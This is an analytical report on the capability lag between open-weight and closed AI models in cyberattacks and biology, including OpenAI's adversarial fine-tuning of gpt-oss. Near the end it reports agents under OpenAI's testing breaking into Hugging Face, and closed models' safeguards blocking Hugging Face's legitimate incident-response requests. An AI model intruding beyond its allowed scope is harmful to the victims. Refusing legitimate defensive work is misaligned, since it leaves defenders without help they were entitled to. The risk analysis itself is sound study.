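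On Epoch's broader measure, GLM-5.3 probably hadn't caught up with Mythos Preview. A lag of six to seven months would put GLM-5.3, released in August, level with the best closed models of January or February, such as Opus 4.6. With the same lag, an open model would match Mythos Preview in October or November at the earliest. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in that period, but none of these evaluations includes it.

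Mythos Preview was also a hard case for such a projection. AISI regards it and GPT-5.5 as some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it has seen, and warned that its July lag estimates didn't show whether open models would repeat them. An open model repeated part of Mythos Preview's jump within five months, which is stronger evidence of a short lag than another match with an ordinary model would have been. The best estimate of the lag is probably about five months for writing exploits and six or more for cyber ability in general.

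The leading closed American models that AISI and CAISI tested in July reached the last stage on 20 of the 41 flaws, a much higher rate than Anthropic found for Mythos Preview. The rate may be higher because some of these models were newer or because the test settings were more favourable.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

The tests above mostly measure a model as its developer published it, but an attacker could train it further. OpenAI tried to account for this before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as they could make it. For biology, they used reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating biological threats and let the model browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it on capture-the-flag problems, exercises in which the attacker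 breaks into a prepared system to find a hidden piece of text.

Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse in both fields than o3, OpenAI's closed reasoning model from April 2025. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level at which its policy requires stronger safeguards. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was perhaps slightly ahead of other open-weight models of the time in biology, but on most of the biology tests, existing open models came close to it without special training. OpenAI concluded that the release would not substantially advance what open models could do, and this contributed to its decision to go ahead.

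The study was unusually careful for a developer's assessment of its own product. It used both a fixed level of danger and the best open models already available as baselines. Both baselines have since changed, which matters more for later releases than for gpt-oss. In July 2026, CAISI (2026) judged GLM-5.2 to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2 and about as capable in cybersecurity as Opus 4.6, both of which are well beyond o3. The developer of a leading open model can no longer argue that even its most dangerous version would fall short of o3, but it can still argue that other open models are nearly as good. That argument gets easier to make as open models improve, however dangerous they become.

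Developers of newer open models have published less about their risks. According to CAISI, Zhipu reported no cyber results of its own for GLM-5.2. For GLM-5.3, it published scores on ExploitBench and another cyber benchmark. Those scores are useful, but they don't show what a determined team could get the model to do with more training, which is the kind of estimate OpenAI set out to make.

Even OpenAI's method can only find the worst case at the time of the test. The weights stay the same afterwards, but people write better software for running models as agents and collect better training data. GLM-5.3's average on ExploitBench rose more than thirteenfold after three changes of settings. A release can also contribute to later models that the study doesn't cover. For instance, other developers have since used gpt-oss as a teacher, and no test of gpt-oss would measure its effect on the student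 models.

### Biology

The evidence on biology is much thinner, and there seems to be no estimate of the open-weight lag in months. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that AI models first matched its expert baseline on open-ended chemistry and biology questions in 2024 and have since exceeded it by up to 60%. That result is for the most capable models, most of which are closed. If open models trail in biology by about as much as they do in other fields, they have had time to reach the 2024 level. But AISI warns against generalizing to other fields from the lags it found in cyber.

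CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 included biology, and the published finding is that it blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models CAISI compared it with. This finding about safeguards is evidence of how easily someone can get an answer, but much weaker evidence of whether the answer is right or would help in a laboratory.

Open developers may reproduce dangerous skills in biology more slowly than in cybersecurity. A program can check within minutes whether an exploit works, so hacking suits reinforcement learning well. Xiaomi's public training tasks for MiMo-V2.6 include reproducing security flaws. A biological experiment can take weeks, and no developer can run hundreds of thousands of them to train a model. Practical laboratory knowledge may also be hard to distil, since Tang and Yang found that one common form of distillation passes on skills much better than facts.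 But much of biology is in published papers, and any model pretrained on scientific text will learn some of it.

Even an expert-level score on written questions is a poor guide to what a beginner could do with a model's help. Wet-lab trials measure this directly by randomly assigning novices to carry out real laboratory procedures with or without an AI model. The only such trial so far used models from mid-2025. Nobody appears to have published one with 2026 models, open or closed, so it is not known whether the marginal risk of the current open models in biology is high or low. Specialised programs don't remove this uncertainty either. Outsiders matched AlphaFold 3's average accuracy within about six months, but someone who has predicted a structure still has all the laboratory work to do.

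A common reply to fears about open models is that making biological or nuclear weapons involves far higher practical barriers than attacking software. The Japanese technology site @IT gives this reply in its report on an analysis by the research firm RedMonk. The barriers are surely higher for materials, equipment and hands-on skill, which is a good reason to treat the cyber risk as more immediate. The argument is less reassuring about biology in the longer run, because a model that can guide someone through laboratory work would lower the skill barrier.

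### Hardware and real defences

Attackers also need hardware to run the model. Kimi K3 is too large for a home computer, but its size is less of an obstacle for a group that can rent chips. Japan's institute cites reports of attackers who avoided paying for hardware by installing an open-weight model on cloud computers they had taken over.

Using these models through a hosted service is cheap. Running GLM-5.3 on all 41 ExploitBench flaws would have cost about $679 at list prices, or about $17 each. AISI estimated that one of GLM-5.2's attempts on the simulated network cost $46, compared with about $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6. Hosting companies could monitor their customers and turn some away. They wouldn't have this chance to stop misuse if the models were small enough to run on a laptop.

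That advantage may be temporary. GLM-5.3 already has a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, with 320 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as K3. In August 2025 Epoch found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier's performance within a year or less. If that held for Mythos Preview, a similar model would run on a well-equipped home computer by about April 2027. The date is little more than an illustration, because the trend comes from general benchmarks and predates the 2026 jumps in cyber capability, but an argument that relies on K3's size could soon stop holding.

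Real systems are also better defended than most tests. ExploitBench runs V8 by itself, whereas an attacker targeting a full browser must get past further protections. The Last Ones has no human defenders, and attacks on it set off no alarms. AISI and CAISI therefore claimed only that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone has given it access, a description that fits the networks of many real organisations.

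Newer evidence is closer to real use. In October, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes in its source code but had not yet shipped them to users. The attacks worked on complete versions of the browser, so the objection about V8 running by itself doesn't apply. Software makers can reduce this risk by shipping fixes sooner after publishing them, which requires no control over open models.

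### Defenders' use of open models

Open models can help defenders for the same reason that they help attackers. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the company that hosts most open models. According to @IT, closed models' safeguards blocked Hugging Face's requests for help, so the company turned to one of Zhipu's GLM models, which The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* identifies as GLM-5.2. Investigating an attack requires asking about malicious code, and a model often can't distinguish such a request from an attacker's.

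Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos, of the nonprofit SaferAI, thinks this overstates the benefit. He points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can, and he opposes releasing dangerous capabilities openly. Delangue runs a business built on open models, but his example is real. It is only one case, though, and nobody has published a measure of how much GLM-5.2 contributed.

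Each of them is probably right about some organisations. One defender's fix for widely used software protects everyone who installs it. Organisations that are slow to install fixes benefit least, and they tend to have the weakly defended networks that current open models can already attack.

The benefit to defenders should also be measured against the help available without open weights. Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Mythos Preview, and Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. OpenAI and Anthropic let registered organisations use their strongest cyber models. If Hugging Face had already had such access, it might not have needed GLM-5.2. Open weights would still matter to organisations that are too small or too far away to be approved, or that can't send sensitive data to an outside company.

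Early access also helps defenders only while open models are behind. In exploit writing, defenders with Mythos Preview had a head start of a little under five months over anyone using GLM-5.3. How much this helped depends on how many of the 10,000 flaws software makers had fixed by late August and how many users had installed the fixes.
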